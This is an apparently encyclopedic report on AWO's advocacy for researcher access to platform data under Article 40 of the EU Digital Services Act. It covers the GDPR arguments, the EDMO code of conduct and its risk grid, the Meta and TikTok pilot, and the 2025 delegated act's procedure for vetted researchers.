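# AWO's advocacy on researcher access to platform data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

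## AWO and the European law on research access to platform data

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's 2022 regulation on online intermediaries, the services through which people post, trade and search online. Article 40 obliges the largest of these services to give researchers data that the companies would otherwise withhold. AWO, a law firm and consultancy specialising in data rights, has argued for such a duty since 2020, mainly through Mathias Vermeulen, a co-founder who works in Brussels.

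Before the DSA, researchers depended on whatever data the companies chose to release. Much of it came through APIs, interfaces that let programs collect data in bulk, and a company could close an API whenever it liked. Facebook cut back its own after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, when it emerged that a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. *The Keys to the Kingdom*, Vermeulen's longest argument for a legal duty, describes how Facebook shut down Instagram's public API and removed functions from others, and how the researcher Alexander Sängerlaub could no longer replicate his own study of the 2017 German election.

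### AWO and its people

AWO grew out of the Cambridge Analytica affair. In the aftermath, the philanthropic organisation Luminate began talking to the future team, paid a consultant to work out a business model and then gave a grant to start the firm. Luminate's launch announcement, *Introducing a new data rights agency*, describes a firm that would take on claims from individuals and challenges to government policy, advise organisations on complying with data law, and do public policy work. Luminate also wanted non-profits and democratic institutions to be able to afford the advice.

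AWO has kept that mixture. CPDP's *Mathias Vermeulen*, a speaker's page from a privacy conference, describes AWO as "a law firm and strategy consultancy". Legal 500's directory entry, *AWO*, also mentions public affairs advice and lists companies, NGOs, foundations, governments and individuals among AWO's clients. Research access is a small part of its work. In social media posts from July to November 2025, AWO (2025) promoted privacy check-ups for Australian organisations, a monthly newsletter on the governance of algorithms and a vacancy in its compliance business.

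Vermeulen led the work on research access, together with Ravi Naik and Laureline Lemoine. From 2014 to 2019 Vermeulen advised Marietje Schaake, a member of the European Parliament, on digital policy, and in the same period he completed a doctorate in European privacy law. He also advised the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, where he developed projects to improve researchers' access to data. Naik is AWO's legal director and is better known for litigation. Aspen Digital's *Ravi Naik* lists cases against Cambridge Analytica, Facebook, Google and the online advertising industry. Lemoine is a senior associate who analyses EU technology law.

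AWO's Brussels company was founded on 6 April 2020 and had three staff in its 2024 accounts, according to Companyweb's *Information about Awo Belgium*, which draws on company filings. AWO's position on Article 40 is therefore, for most purposes, what Vermeulen and one or two colleagues have written under their own names.

### Adviser and advocate

Vermeulen (2022) gives the fullest statement of his interests at the end of *Researcher Access to Platform Data*, a commentary from September 2022. He declared that over the previous five years he had received funding to study the topic from Reset (which funds work on technology and democracy), the Mozilla Foundation, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, and George Washington University. He said he had also advised every EU regulator and lawmaker with a part in the subject, among them national governments, members of the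 European Parliament and the European Commission.

The advice concerned the same three initiatives that the commentary assesses: the DSA; the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, a set of voluntary commitments by platforms; and a draft code of conduct on sharing platform data in line with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. AWO had drafted the code of conduct itself, for a working group of the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of researchers and fact-checkers who study disinformation.

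It is not unusual for one person to fill both roles, because officials writing rules on a technical subject turn to people who have already worked on it, and those people usually have a view of what the rules should be. Vermeulen had published his view two years before. None of the four funders is a company bound by Article 40, so the declared funding does not suggest a bias towards the platforms. The funders do have an interest in more research and more openness, and a consultancy that sells advice on digital regulation can expect more work when there is more regulation.

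Readers can check what Vermeulen writes about the wording of the law against the law itself, but his forecasts and his judgements of how much a document mattered deserve more caution. In 2022 he thought it "very likely" that an independent body to review researchers and their proposals would exist within 18 months. More than two years later, Albert (2024) noted in *Researcher access to platform data*, an account of a workshop of researchers and lawyers, that no advisory body had yet received formal recognition. Vermeulen (2024) called the report of the EDMO working group "influential" in *Reading the European Commission's Proposed Implementation of DSA Article 40*, an October 2024 commentary on the Commission's draft rules. He may well be right, but he did not mention there that his own firm had drafted the working group's code.

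### What the DSA asks of the largest services

The DSA's strictest duties apply only to online platforms and search engines with an average of more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. The Commission designates them individually, regardless of turnover. Below, "very large platform" includes these search engines. *EU Calls For Best Ideas to Facilitate Access to Platform Data* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2023) reports that the first designations, in April 2023, covered 17 platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and Pinterest, and two search engines, Google Search and Bing. The category extends well beyond social media. A July 2025 list in Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms* includes the shops Temu and Shein, several pornography sites and Wikipedia.

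Article 34 requires each of these companies to assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design, working or use of its service. The term covers harms to society at large, in four groups:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child;
- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security;
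- negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

A company must report on this risk assessment at least once a year, take measures against the risks it has found, and submit both to an independent audit. The first account of a platform's effects on society therefore comes from the platform itself, and Article 40 is there partly to let other people check it. In 2022, Vermeulen described researchers as "pathfinders and quasi-auditors", who can find risks that a company's own assessment missed and test whether its remedies work. He suggested they might ask whether YouTube's recommendations amplify misinformation about COVID-19, whether LinkedIn shows job advertisements in a discriminatory way, or whether Meta's moderation is good enough to keep hate speech in Dutch or Bulgarian away from users.

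Two of those examples concern recommender systems, the software that selects and ranks what a platform shows each user, such as videos in a feed or search results. According to a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023), Article 34 expressly requires companies to consider the design of their recommender systems when they assess risks. Article 38 also requires them to offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling, the automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as their tastes. A study of whether a feed pushes harmful material at teenagers is therefore the kind of research that Article 40 is clearly meant to support.

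Each member state appoints a national regulator for the DSA, the Digital Services Coordinator. For non-public data, the coordinator in the country where a platform has its EU establishment matters most. For most of the very large platforms that country is Ireland, so the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, does a large share of the work for the whole Union.

### Two routes to the data

Researchers can obtain data under two different paragraphs of Article 40, and much confusion about the law comes from mixing them up. (Paragraph 1 gives regulators access of their own, to check whether a company complies with the DSA.)

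Paragraph 4 concerns data that outsiders cannot see, such as records of what a platform's recommender system showed to which users. A researcher applies for such data to a Digital Services Coordinator, for one specific project. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain that the application may go to the coordinator in the researcher's own country, but the coordinator in the platform's country decides. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, show that the data will be safe, and promise to publish the results free of charge. If the coordinator approves the application, the applicant becomes a "vetted researcher" and the coordinator sends the platform a "reasoned request", a formal demand for specified data. The platform can ask for changes to the request but does not choose who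 gets the data.

Paragraph 12 concerns publicly accessible data, such as public posts and the number of times people have shared them. Researchers ask the platform directly, without going through a regulator, and the platform must provide access without undue delay, in real time where technically possible. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* gives a library or API of public posts as an example. Applicants need no affiliation with a research organisation, so other kinds of non-profit groups can apply, though they must still meet the conditions on commercial independence, funding and data security. Research under paragraph 12 must concern systemic risks, whereas vetted researchers may also study whether a platform's measures against those risks are adequate.

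People in the field nicknamed paragraph 12 the "CrowdTangle provision", after a Facebook tool that gave approved researchers figures on reactions, shares and comments for public pages and groups. The provision's weak point is that the company handles requests itself. Researchers who are refused can complain to a coordinator or to the Commission, but the Commission looks for signs of systematic failure by a platform and does not rule on single cases. By October 2025, the Commission had opened formal proceedings against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok, in each case partly over access to public data.

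Most of AWO's proposals concern paragraph 4, because non-public data raise the harder questions of privacy and trust. Access under this paragraph also took the longest to become available.

### From a draft paper to a working procedure

In November 2020 Vermeulen published the first draft of *The Keys to the Kingdom*, which recommended that the EU legally require platforms to make data available to independent researchers. The Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020, with such a requirement in what was then Article 31. The draft was published far too late to have led to a clause in a law of this size, and Vermeulen himself dates EU politicians' interest in researchers' requests for data to 2018. The dates do not show whether private advice from him or anyone else shaped the clause.

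Parliament and Council adopted the DSA on 19 October 2022, and it entered into force on 16 November. Article 31 of the draft had become Article 40. The legislators left the procedure for accessing non-public data to a delegated act, which is secondary legislation written by the Commission. Until the Commission adopted one, coordinators could not begin to process applications under paragraph 4. In September 2022 Vermeulen expected the act within 18 months, but it took nearly three years.

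The Commission opened a call for evidence on 25 April 2023, the same week it designated the first 19 services. Five days later Vermeulen and Lemoine published a short article publicising the call. They described Article 40 as potentially "the sleeping giant of the legislation" and urged people to respond, since the answers could shape regulation in the EU and perhaps elsewhere. They explained that the Commission wanted to know what data researchers needed, how applications and vetting could work, what technical form access should take, and how to make publicly available data easier to reach. The Commission also suggested that respondents be familiar with the EDMO report on data access, so AWO's drafting became part of the consultation's background reading, though Vermeulen and Lemoine did not point this out. The call closed on 31 May with 133 contributions.

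According to Albert, the Commission had hoped to present a draft in early 2024, but it did not do so until 29 October. Vermeulen's commentary appeared the same day. He welcomed the proposed central web portal for applications and the "data inventory", an overview that each platform would publish of the data researchers can request. But he observed that the draft left national coordinators to work out what phrases like "independent from commercial interests" mean. On 18 November he was one of three presenters at the workshop that Albert describes, which the DSA Observatory, a research project on the law, had organised to help people prepare their feedback. Participants criticised several parts of the draft, most sharply the rules on disputes. They spoke on condition that their remarks would not be attributed to individuals, so none of that criticism can be attributed to AWO.

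Feedback on the draft closed on 10 December 2024. There were 109 contributions, mainly from researchers, coordinators and businesses, according to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025). The Commission had planned to adopt the act in the first quarter of 2025 but adopted it on 2 July. The adopted text renames the "data inventory" the "DSA data catalogue". It covers only Article 40(4), so it sets out no detailed procedure for access to publicly accessible data under Article 40(12). Vermeulen had thought in 2022 that the delegated act might clarify how that access would work, and the Commission had asked about publicly accessible data in 2023.

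Parliament and Council then had three months to object. The final version, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), appeared in the Official Journal on 9 October and entered into force on 29 October 2025. Researchers could apply for non-public data through the portal from that day, almost five years after Vermeulen's first draft.

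## AWO's case that privacy law permits data sharing

Platforms often cited the GDPR when they refused to give researchers data. In *The Keys to the Kingdom*, Vermeulen argued that the GDPR already allows companies to share personal data for research, though he conceded that there were valid arguments on both sides. Companies tend to refuse when sharing depends on a legal argument that could fail and expose them to large fines. Vermeulen thought a statutory duty to share would remove that uncertainty. Companies also had little to gain from sharing, since research could bring criticism and regulation, so a cautious reading of privacy law suited them.

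### The failure of voluntary access

Vermeulen's main evidence is Social Science One, a partnership with Facebook that Gary King of Harvard and Nate Persily of Stanford announced in April 2018. A commission of senior academics would act as an intermediary between the company and the researchers. That July the partnership promised about a petabyte of data, or a million gigabytes, on almost every public web link that Facebook users had clicked. In September 2019 it released 7 gigabytes, covering 32 million links. The release contained summary data, which takes up far less space than the underlying records, but researchers had wanted the records. The 83 scholars whose proposals had won funding received only part of what they expected, and some could not complete their research.

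Part of the delay was technical, because Facebook had to build a system for giving outsiders specific data. But the company's main explanation was that the GDPR and a consent decree (a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission) prevented researchers from analysing data on individuals, even with the names removed. It gave no detailed reasons at the time. The academics in charge asked the platforms for formal written analyses of any such legal barriers and argued that the GDPR was more permissive. They eventually accepted Facebook's interpretation, and the released data contained random noise that made them considerably less useful.

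Facebook used the same argument about political advertising. It had opened a public library of political ads under the EU's voluntary code on disinformation. Because of bugs, researchers who planned to track ads before the European elections of May 2019 could download what they needed on only two days in six weeks. The library also left out the criteria advertisers had used to choose their audiences. Facebook said privately that the GDPR prevented it from releasing those criteria.

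### Three categories of data

A general appeal to the GDPR hides differences between kinds of data, which Vermeulen sorted into three categories:

- **Non-personal data**, such as viewing figures, the factors that determine how a platform ranks content, and the results of experiments that compare two versions of a feature. The GDPR does not apply to them.
- **Personal data**, meaning anything that relates to an identifiable person, such as account details or an IP address. Companies may share them under certain conditions.
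- **Sensitive data**, which the GDPR calls "special category" data. They reveal things like a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation. Using or sharing them is forbidden unless an exception applies.

Vermeulen put information about advertisers' targeting options in the first category, where the GDPR is no reason to withhold it. The distinction is less clear in practice, because the targeting criteria for a very small audience can reveal something about the people in it. Most of the research he had in mind would also require data outside the first category. To learn why people share false stories, researchers need data about those people, and to learn whether the stories appeal to political or racial prejudice, they may also need sensitive data.

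### Three legal grounds for sharing

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds to do anything with personal data, including sharing it. Vermeulen examined three: consent, legitimate interests and legal obligation.

Consent must be freely given, specific and informed. A sentence in the terms of service would probably not be enough, because users cannot negotiate those terms. A platform could instead invite some of its users to join a particular study, but this creates problems for the research. Researchers often settle on a question only after the data exist, so they cannot explain it beforehand. Participants can withdraw at any time. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse, so a study of conspiracy theories might miss many of the believers. People who know they are being studied may also behave differently.

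A platform that shares data on the ground of legitimate interests does not need each user's consent, but it must pass a three-part test, which Vermeulen took from a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The interest must be legitimate, the use of the data must be necessary to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Scientific research can be a legitimate interest. But to apply the test, the platform would have to know the purpose of the study, judge whether the method was necessary and inspect the researchers' safeguards. It could then turn down a project because it disliked the topic. Vermeulen thought relying on consent carried the same risk, since the platform would still have to assess the purpose and design of the research. His objection would be much weaker if someone other than the platform made these assessments.

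The third ground applies when a company must share data to comply with EU or national law. When Vermeulen wrote, no EU law required this for general research, but the proposed DSA would. A regulator would decide on each request, so the company would no longer have to judge for itself whether the research was justified, and it would lose its main legal reason for refusing.

### What a duty leaves unsettled

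A platform with a legal ground for sharing data must still provide no more than the research requires, keep the data secure and meet its duties to inform users. It also needs a separate exception to share sensitive data. The GDPR relaxes several rules for research, but only with "appropriate safeguards", which it does not specify for studies of social media. National laws also differ on when researchers may use sensitive data and when people can demand to see or correct what researchers hold about them. A platform's duty to share data under the DSA does not help researchers who seek data outside the DSA's procedure.

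Vermeulen therefore also wanted a code of conduct under Article 40 of the GDPR, which lets organisations in a sector write detailed rules for applying the law. The code could say who counts as a researcher, what safeguards researchers and platforms need, when data are anonymous, what platforms must tell users and which rights users keep. A national data protection authority must approve the code. If it covers several countries, the authority first refers it to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the Commission can then give the code force throughout the EU.

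Others besides Vermeulen had the idea. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's institutions, had encouraged a code of this kind. EDMO opened a public call for comments on such a code on 24 November 2020, three days before the first draft of Vermeulen's essay appeared, so the published essay cannot have prompted the call.

### How AWO and the working group wrote the code

EDMO set up its working group in May 2021. Its chair was Rebekah Tromble, who directs the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics at George Washington University. Seven of the twelve members came from universities and research institutes, two from the non-profits Access Now and the Future of Privacy Forum, and three from Meta, Twitter and Google. AWO was not a member. According to EDMO's *Report of the European Digital Media Observatory’s Working Group on Platform-to-Researcher Data* (2022), AWO's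 job, led by Vermeulen and Naik, was to draft the code under the group's guidance and advise on the GDPR. George Washington University, which Vermeulen declared as a funder in 2022, raised foundation money for the group.

AWO wrote five briefing notes, totalling 146 pages, on the meaning of "research", the legal grounds, the responsibilities of each party, security, and transfers of data outside the EU. The group discussed them at ten meetings between June and November 2021. AWO and Tromble then drafted the code between January and March 2022, and the members commented on several versions. A majority approved publication of the report, which appeared on 31 May. AWO clearly had a strong influence on the wording, but the report cannot be taken as AWO's own position because it is a compromise among twelve people, three of whom worked for companies that would have to share data.

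The code goes further than Vermeulen's essay, in which he looked for a legal ground that would cover the act of sharing. Under the code, a platform that collected its data lawfully needs no new ground to share it, because the GDPR presumes that research is compatible with the platform's original purpose for collecting the data. Researchers do need their own ground, usually legitimate interests or, where the law provides for it, the public interest. The researchers and their institution therefore apply the three-part test instead of the platform, which removes part of the gatekeeping problem. However, the platform still checks that the project qualifies as research and that its safeguards are adequate. The working group wanted an independent intermediary body to take over that check.

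The presumption does not extend to sensitive data. The platform and the researchers each need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR to process such data, and the research exception works only where EU or national law gives effect to it. The code includes some 50 pages on the laws of ten jurisdictions to help them determine whether the research exception applies.

### The risk grid

The code includes a method for matching safeguards to risk. Researchers rate their project on two scales, which are how far people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way and how badly the research could affect their rights, including if someone stole or misused the data. Research that users would not expect is still allowed, but it needs more safeguards.

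People who write technically public posts can expect very different audiences. A Facebook group for a family reunion may be open to everyone, but its members are writing for their relatives, while a celebrity who posts in a fan group wants a large audience.

The two scales form four quadrants, from A (highest risk) to D (lowest). Potential impact counts for more than users' expectations, so a high-impact project that users would expect falls in B, and a low-impact project that they would not expect falls in C.

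Two hypothetical projects illustrate the extremes. In the first, researchers count how often well-known television weather presenters link to official advice in their public posts during a heatwave. The presenters expect strangers to read these posts, and the count is unlikely to harm them, so the project belongs in D. In the second, researchers infer ordinary users' religions from a year of their memberships in closed groups and compare each person's religion with the harassment that person reported. The project belongs in A because few users would expect this, and a leak could expose them to discrimination or violence.

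| Safeguard | Weather presenters (D) | Religion and harassment (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting only necessary data | Required | Required |
| Ethical and methodological review | Required | Required |
| Replacing names with codes | Recommended where appropriate, but of little use for famous people | Recommended where appropriate, with close attention to whether someone could reverse it |
| Training for researchers and audits of the platform's data | Recommended | Recommended |
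| Means of access | No special means; user registration recommended on platform systems | A "clean room", a secure online environment where researchers analyse data but cannot export the high-risk records |
| Encryption, restricted access and prompt deletion of unneeded data | No specific requirement for encryption or access limits; the data plan must cover storage and deletion | Required for data on the researchers' own systems |
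| Storage of high-risk results | Not applicable | In the clean room, or after encrypted transfer in an equally secure room elsewhere |

For B and C, the code recommends a restricted-access API that lets approved researchers download data to their own systems. Password protection is enough for C, while B also requires encrypted storage and either two-factor authentication or a secure private connection.

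Under the code, researchers must rate the data they produce as well as the data they receive. In one of its examples, a team collects public posts about celebrities, which look harmless, and then infers the political views of the people who wrote them. Those inferences need category A protections. This is sensible, because a rule based only on the data requested would miss the most sensitive information in the project. New inferences can also change a rating halfway through a study, so the code calls for regular reassessment.

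### Safeguards the group did not recommend

The group considered two stronger technical protections and recommended neither, though the code does not forbid them. One was differential privacy, which was used to add noise to the Social Science One data. It adds random variation to figures so that nobody can easily work out whether a particular person is among them. Researchers get a "privacy budget" that limits how many analyses they can run, which makes it hard to explore unfamiliar data. Small datasets need more noise, so they lose the most accuracy. The group also objected that a repeated analysis gives a different answer each time. This happens when a system adds new noise to every answer, but not when a company adds noise to a dataset once, before releasing it.

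The other was to let researchers submit code to the platform and receive the results without seeing the data. The HathiTrust Research Center uses such a system for a large collection of digitised books, many of them under copyright. The group thought this approach unsuitable for platform data because researchers could not explore the data or find errors in their code. They would also have to trust that the company had given them a sound dataset, and their work would be less independent.

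### Objections and missing institutions

Twitter and Meta supported the project but attached letters setting out what they thought was unfinished. Twitter saw "considerable uncertainty" about each side's responsibilities for sensitive data, which much social research would involve. It also objected to the code's suggestion that platforms keep data longer when researchers are likely to need them, for instance after an election or a war. Twitter replied that researchers also need data from quiet periods for comparison, and that keeping so much data would be hard to reconcile with existing retention rules. This objection is strong because, although the GDPR permits longer storage for research, the code itself says that platforms may not keep data on pure speculation. Twitter also found the definition of a research organisation too loose, although Tromble told Hendrix (2022), in *Working Group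 Publishes New Draft Code for Researcher Access to Platform Data*, that the GDPR itself sets a high bar.

The code also lacked two bodies it needed before it could take effect. One was a code owner, an organisation to represent those who would follow the code. This is usually an industry association, but none represented platforms, universities and civil society together. The other was a monitoring body, accredited by a data protection authority, to check that signatories followed the rules. The working group had neither the mandate nor the money to create them.

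### The EDMO pilot

EDMO tested the code in a pilot that began in October 2023. *Report on the EDMO DSA Data Access Pilot* (Tromble and de Vreese, 2024) describes a rehearsal of the DSA's procedure for non-public data. The participants were Meta and TikTok, researchers from the Institut Mines-Télécom in France and the University of Amsterdam, and the DSA regulators and data protection authorities of France, the Netherlands and Ireland. A scholar acted as the independent intermediary body and collected expert reviews.

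The companies agreed beforehand which data they would provide. Meta offered individual records, with codes in place of names, of how users viewed and engaged with posts containing web links. TikTok offered records of users' complaints about content and the outcomes of those complaints. Both companies placed the data with CASD, a French centre that gives researchers remote access to confidential data in a secure environment. Under the code's method, the projects were probably medium risk and did not need a secure environment, but EDMO wanted to test one that no platform controlled.

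The French and Dutch regulators approved the applications and passed them to Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which never issued the mock reasoned requests. The report attributes this to several delays, including those caused by staff changes at the Coimisiún and overstretched data protection authorities. The researchers got Meta's data, but not TikTok's. TikTok wanted a direct contract with the researchers, and the two sides could not agree on questions such as who would be responsible for a data breach or for sensitive information the researchers might infer. At least one researcher was unwilling to sign.

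Meta required no such contract, but it refused to show EDMO or the researchers its agreement with CASD. It also wanted to cut off access after 30 days, citing the same consent decree that Facebook had invoked against Social Science One. EDMO knew that the Federal Trade Commission had publicly warned the company not to use the decree to justify hindering good-faith research. When EDMO objected, Meta acknowledged that the decree did not require a 30-day limit and agreed to 90 days. The researchers still ran out of time, and their partial checks suggested that some data were missing. The episode supports Vermeulen's view that a company's account of its legal limits needs outside scrutiny. It is weaker evidence of how companies behave under a legal duty, because neither company was obliged to provide anything.

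The pilot also exposed a weakness in the risk grid. Researchers had to rate the risk and propose safeguards when they applied, before they knew exactly what data they would get. Suppose a team asks for users' years of birth and proposes a secure environment because such detail makes people easier to identify. If the platform holds only broad age bands, the team has accepted restrictions it may not need. If the data turn out to be more revealing than expected, the proposed safeguards may be too weak. Even in the pilot, where the companies supplied detailed descriptions of their datasets, the researchers could not complete a standard data protection assessment because they did not know how many people the data would cover or what terms the contracts would contain. Tromble and de Vreese recommended that regulators approve researchers on the best information available and let them revise their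 safeguards later.

The two authors do not list AWO among the participants, and staff at Tromble's institute ran the pilot day to day. AWO's known connection to the pilot is indirect, in that the organisers took the risk method and much of the application form from the draft code.

### A code still in draft

When EDMO (2022) announced the working group's report, it expected data protection authorities to approve the code after further consultation "in the coming weeks". This was far too optimistic, because the code had no owner and no monitoring body. In December 2024 Tromble and de Vreese still described it as a draft. EDMO's web page *Access To Data*, still online in August 2026, also mentions a draft awaiting further consultation. EDMO reported no approval in these updates, and there has very likely been none.

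An approved code, together with a data sharing agreement, could have served as a legal basis for sending personal data to researchers outside the EU. Universities anywhere in the world can apply for non-public data under the DSA, including those in countries whose privacy laws fall short of the GDPR, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access*. The Commission's draft delegated act would have required Digital Services Coordinators to seek advice from data protection authorities, but the final act only allows them to. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in final form in September 2026, have a section on codes of conduct but none on researchers' access to data.

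## Who approves researchers and settles disputes

Vermeulen objected to voluntary sharing mainly because the platform judged each project. Under Article 40(4), the Digital Services Coordinator in the platform's country instead decides who receives non-public data, on what terms and for how long. The company can then ask for changes on two grounds.

### The path of a request

The lead researcher applies through the DSA data access portal, which the Commission runs. The application can go straight to the coordinator in the platform's country or first to the coordinator in the researcher's own country, which gives an initial opinion and forwards the application. The portal handles only the paperwork, and the data are shared separately. Vermeulen thought a single portal would stop each country from inventing its own procedure and timetable.

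Under the European Commission draft he was discussing, the first coordinator had five working days to check that an application was complete, and the deciding coordinator then had 21 working days to issue a reasoned request or explain a refusal. The final act drops the separate check and gives the deciding coordinator 80 working days.

| Step | Deadline in force | Where it is set | October 2024 draft |
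|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator issues a reasoned request or explains a refusal | 80 working days from application; the coordinator can extend this if it gives reasons | Delegated act, Article 7 | 5 + 21 working days, also extendable |
| Platform asks for an amendment | 15 days from receiving the request | DSA, Article 40(5) | Same |
| Coordinator decides on the amendment | 15 days | DSA, Article 40(6) | Same |
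| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days from that decision | Delegated act, Article 13(1) | No deadline |
| Both sides agree on a mediator and begin | 20 working days from the platform's request | Delegated act, Article 13(4) | No deadline |
| Mediation ends | At most 40 working days after it begins | Delegated act, Article 13(9) | At most two months |
| Platform gives access | Date in the reasoned request | Delegated act, Article 10(1) | Same |

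If every stage takes its full time, a disputed request lasts nearly eight months, without counting public holidays or extensions.

When a coordinator issues a reasoned request, Article 11 of the delegated act requires it to publish a summary on the portal, including the topic, platform, data and terms of access. Vermeulen expected these summaries to quickly show researchers which proposals were likely to succeed. But coordinators do not have to publish refusals, so later applicants can learn from a failed application only if the people who made it describe it.

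### Who counts as a researcher

The Commission's 2020 proposal would have given access only to researchers at academic institutions who had a proven record of expertise. Vermeulen criticised the restriction to academic institutions, which would have excluded people doing similar work at non-profit organisations.

The adopted DSA drops the requirement for a record of expertise and requires researchers to be affiliated with a "research organisation", as defined in the EU's 2019 copyright directive. This can be a university, a research institute or any other body whose main goal is scientific research, or education that includes research. It must work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. A company with decisive influence over the organisation may not get preferential access to its results.

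Under Recital 97 of the DSA, the term "research organisation" may include civil society organisations that conduct scientific research mainly to support their public-interest mission. Recitals explain a law's purpose and guide its interpretation, but are not binding. The law therefore moved towards Vermeulen's position, though a journalist with no link to a research organisation still cannot use this route.

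Twitter worried in 2022 that a loose definition would let in advocacy organisations. The recital makes that concern reasonable, because a campaigning group may do careful research and still want a particular answer. The DSA partly addresses this through other conditions, which require the group to disclose its funding, justify the data it wants and publish its results free of charge. None of these conditions excludes a group for having a political aim. A coordinator must decide whether the group's work is scientific research, and coordinators in different countries could decide differently.

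Independence from commercial interests is also open to interpretation, as Vermeulen observed of the draft. The final act slightly eases the burden of proof by replacing the draft's requirement for documentation of independence with a declaration, under Article 8, covering commercial interests "relevant to the specific project". It still does not specify which interests are disqualifying. A university department with a research grant from one platform, for example, cannot tell from the text whether it may study a competitor.

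### Researchers outside the EU

Vermeulen read Article 40 as open to research organisations anywhere in the world, as long as they study systemic risks in the EU. He relied on the legal scholar Martin Husovec, who pointed out that nothing in the DSA limits access to researchers based in the EU. The final act fits this reading, since it has rules for sending personal data abroad.

Those rules come from the GDPR. Personal data can leave the EU freely if the Commission has issued an "adequacy decision", a finding that the destination protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Otherwise the sender usually needs another safeguard, most often standard contract terms approved by the Commission, and must check that the destination's laws do not undermine them. Data protection authorities also treat remote access from outside the EU as a transfer, so the rules apply even if the data stays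 on a European server.

Vermeulen called this good news for research organisations in countries with an adequacy decision, among which he included the United States and Canada. That was too optimistic, because a typical American or Canadian university would still need contract terms or some other safeguard. The 2023 decision on the United States covers only organisations that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which is open only to those under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission or the Department of Transportation. The commission's authority does not generally extend to non-profit or state universities. The Canadian decision covers recipients subject to the country's privacy law for commercial organisations, which generally does not apply to universities' core academic work.

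Vermeulen also worried about transfers to countries without an adequacy decision, because he thought few coordinators would proceed if the data protection authority gave a negative opinion. That risk is smaller now that coordinators do not have to ask for an opinion. Under Article 10(3) of the delegated act, the reasoned request must explain the need for a suitable transfer mechanism, and the platform must act on it. The data protection authority can still enforce the GDPR if it thinks the transfer is unlawful.

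### When a platform objects

A platform can ask the coordinator to amend a reasoned request it receives if the platform does not have access to the data, or if giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, "in particular trade secrets". In either case, the platform must propose another way to give access, or other data that would serve the same purpose.

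Vermeulen called the second ground too broad. Almost anything a company knows about its own product could count as confidential, and the data researchers most want, such as how a feed ranks posts, are often commercially valuable. The adopted DSA still includes this ground.

Other parts of the law limit what a company can achieve by objecting to a data request. According to recital 97 of the DSA, commercial interests should not lead to a refusal of data that the research needs. Article 12(3) of the delegated act requires the coordinator to consider whether the company has substantiated the vulnerability, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the terms of access already reduce the risk. Under recital 21 of the delegated act, commercial considerations can be a reason to change the means of access, for instance by adding security requirements, but are not automatic grounds for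 refusal. The corresponding recital in the draft only told coordinators to consider companies' legitimate interests, including trade secrets.

Suppose a team asks to download records of the signals that a video platform uses to rank clips, and the platform says a leak would help its competitors. The coordinator could require the team to work in a secure environment from which it cannot remove the records. The team would still get its data, though perhaps with less freedom to use them. The wording of the final text addresses much of Vermeulen's concern, but a coordinator could still accept substitute data that answer a narrower question.

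A company that says it lacks the data must also substantiate this, and the coordinator considers whether the problem is permanent or temporary. Under Recital 21, valid reasons include encryption and the data not existing.

If the coordinator rejects the amendment, the platform can ask for mediation at its own expense. Under the draft, the platform proposed a mediator and the coordinator checked the mediator's independence and experience. Vermeulen described this arrangement in his commentary without objecting to it. Under Article 13 of the final act, the two sides must agree on the mediator, and the coordinator may decline to take part. If mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands. The researcher has a right to know that mediation has been requested but can join only if the coordinator invites them.

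Mediation does not prevent either side from going to court. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a 2026 guide from an Irish law firm, advises that a platform that thinks a researcher is not entitled to any data may have to challenge the reasoned request itself. The appeal routes for this, in Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009*, have tight time limits. A company with a strong objection therefore has a reason to sue before anyone has tried to negotiate.

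Article 15 of the act limits the conditions a platform can add once it has to hand over the data. The platform cannot impose its own terms for processing personal data, or rules on storage and deletion that hinder the research, unless the reasoned request contains them. It must also supply the documentation needed to understand the data. These rules address two problems from the EDMO pilot, in which TikTok insisted on its own contract and Meta tried to end access after 30 days. Contracts are still possible, however. The coordinator can take proposed agreements into account when it sets the terms, and Matheson lists signing agreements alongside granting access.

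### The independent intermediary body

The EDMO working group wanted a permanent intermediary body, independent of both platforms and researchers, to do much of this assessment. It would have reviewed researchers' qualifications, proposals and safeguards, as well as the datasets that platforms supplied.

Meta and Twitter supported having an outside intermediary decide which researchers to approve. They had good reason to, since a platform that approves a careless researcher may be blamed for a leak, and one that turns down a good researcher looks obstructive. CDT Europe, a digital-rights organisation, also sought an intermediary, so the support did not come only from companies with data to protect.

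In September 2022 Vermeulen had some grounds for thinking that a body would very likely exist by March 2024. Under the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, revised that June, platforms could commit to developing and funding an independent third party to vet researchers and their proposals. Article 40(13) of the DSA also mentions "independent advisory mechanisms". When the draft delegated act let coordinators consult such mechanisms, Vermeulen connected this with the working group's report.

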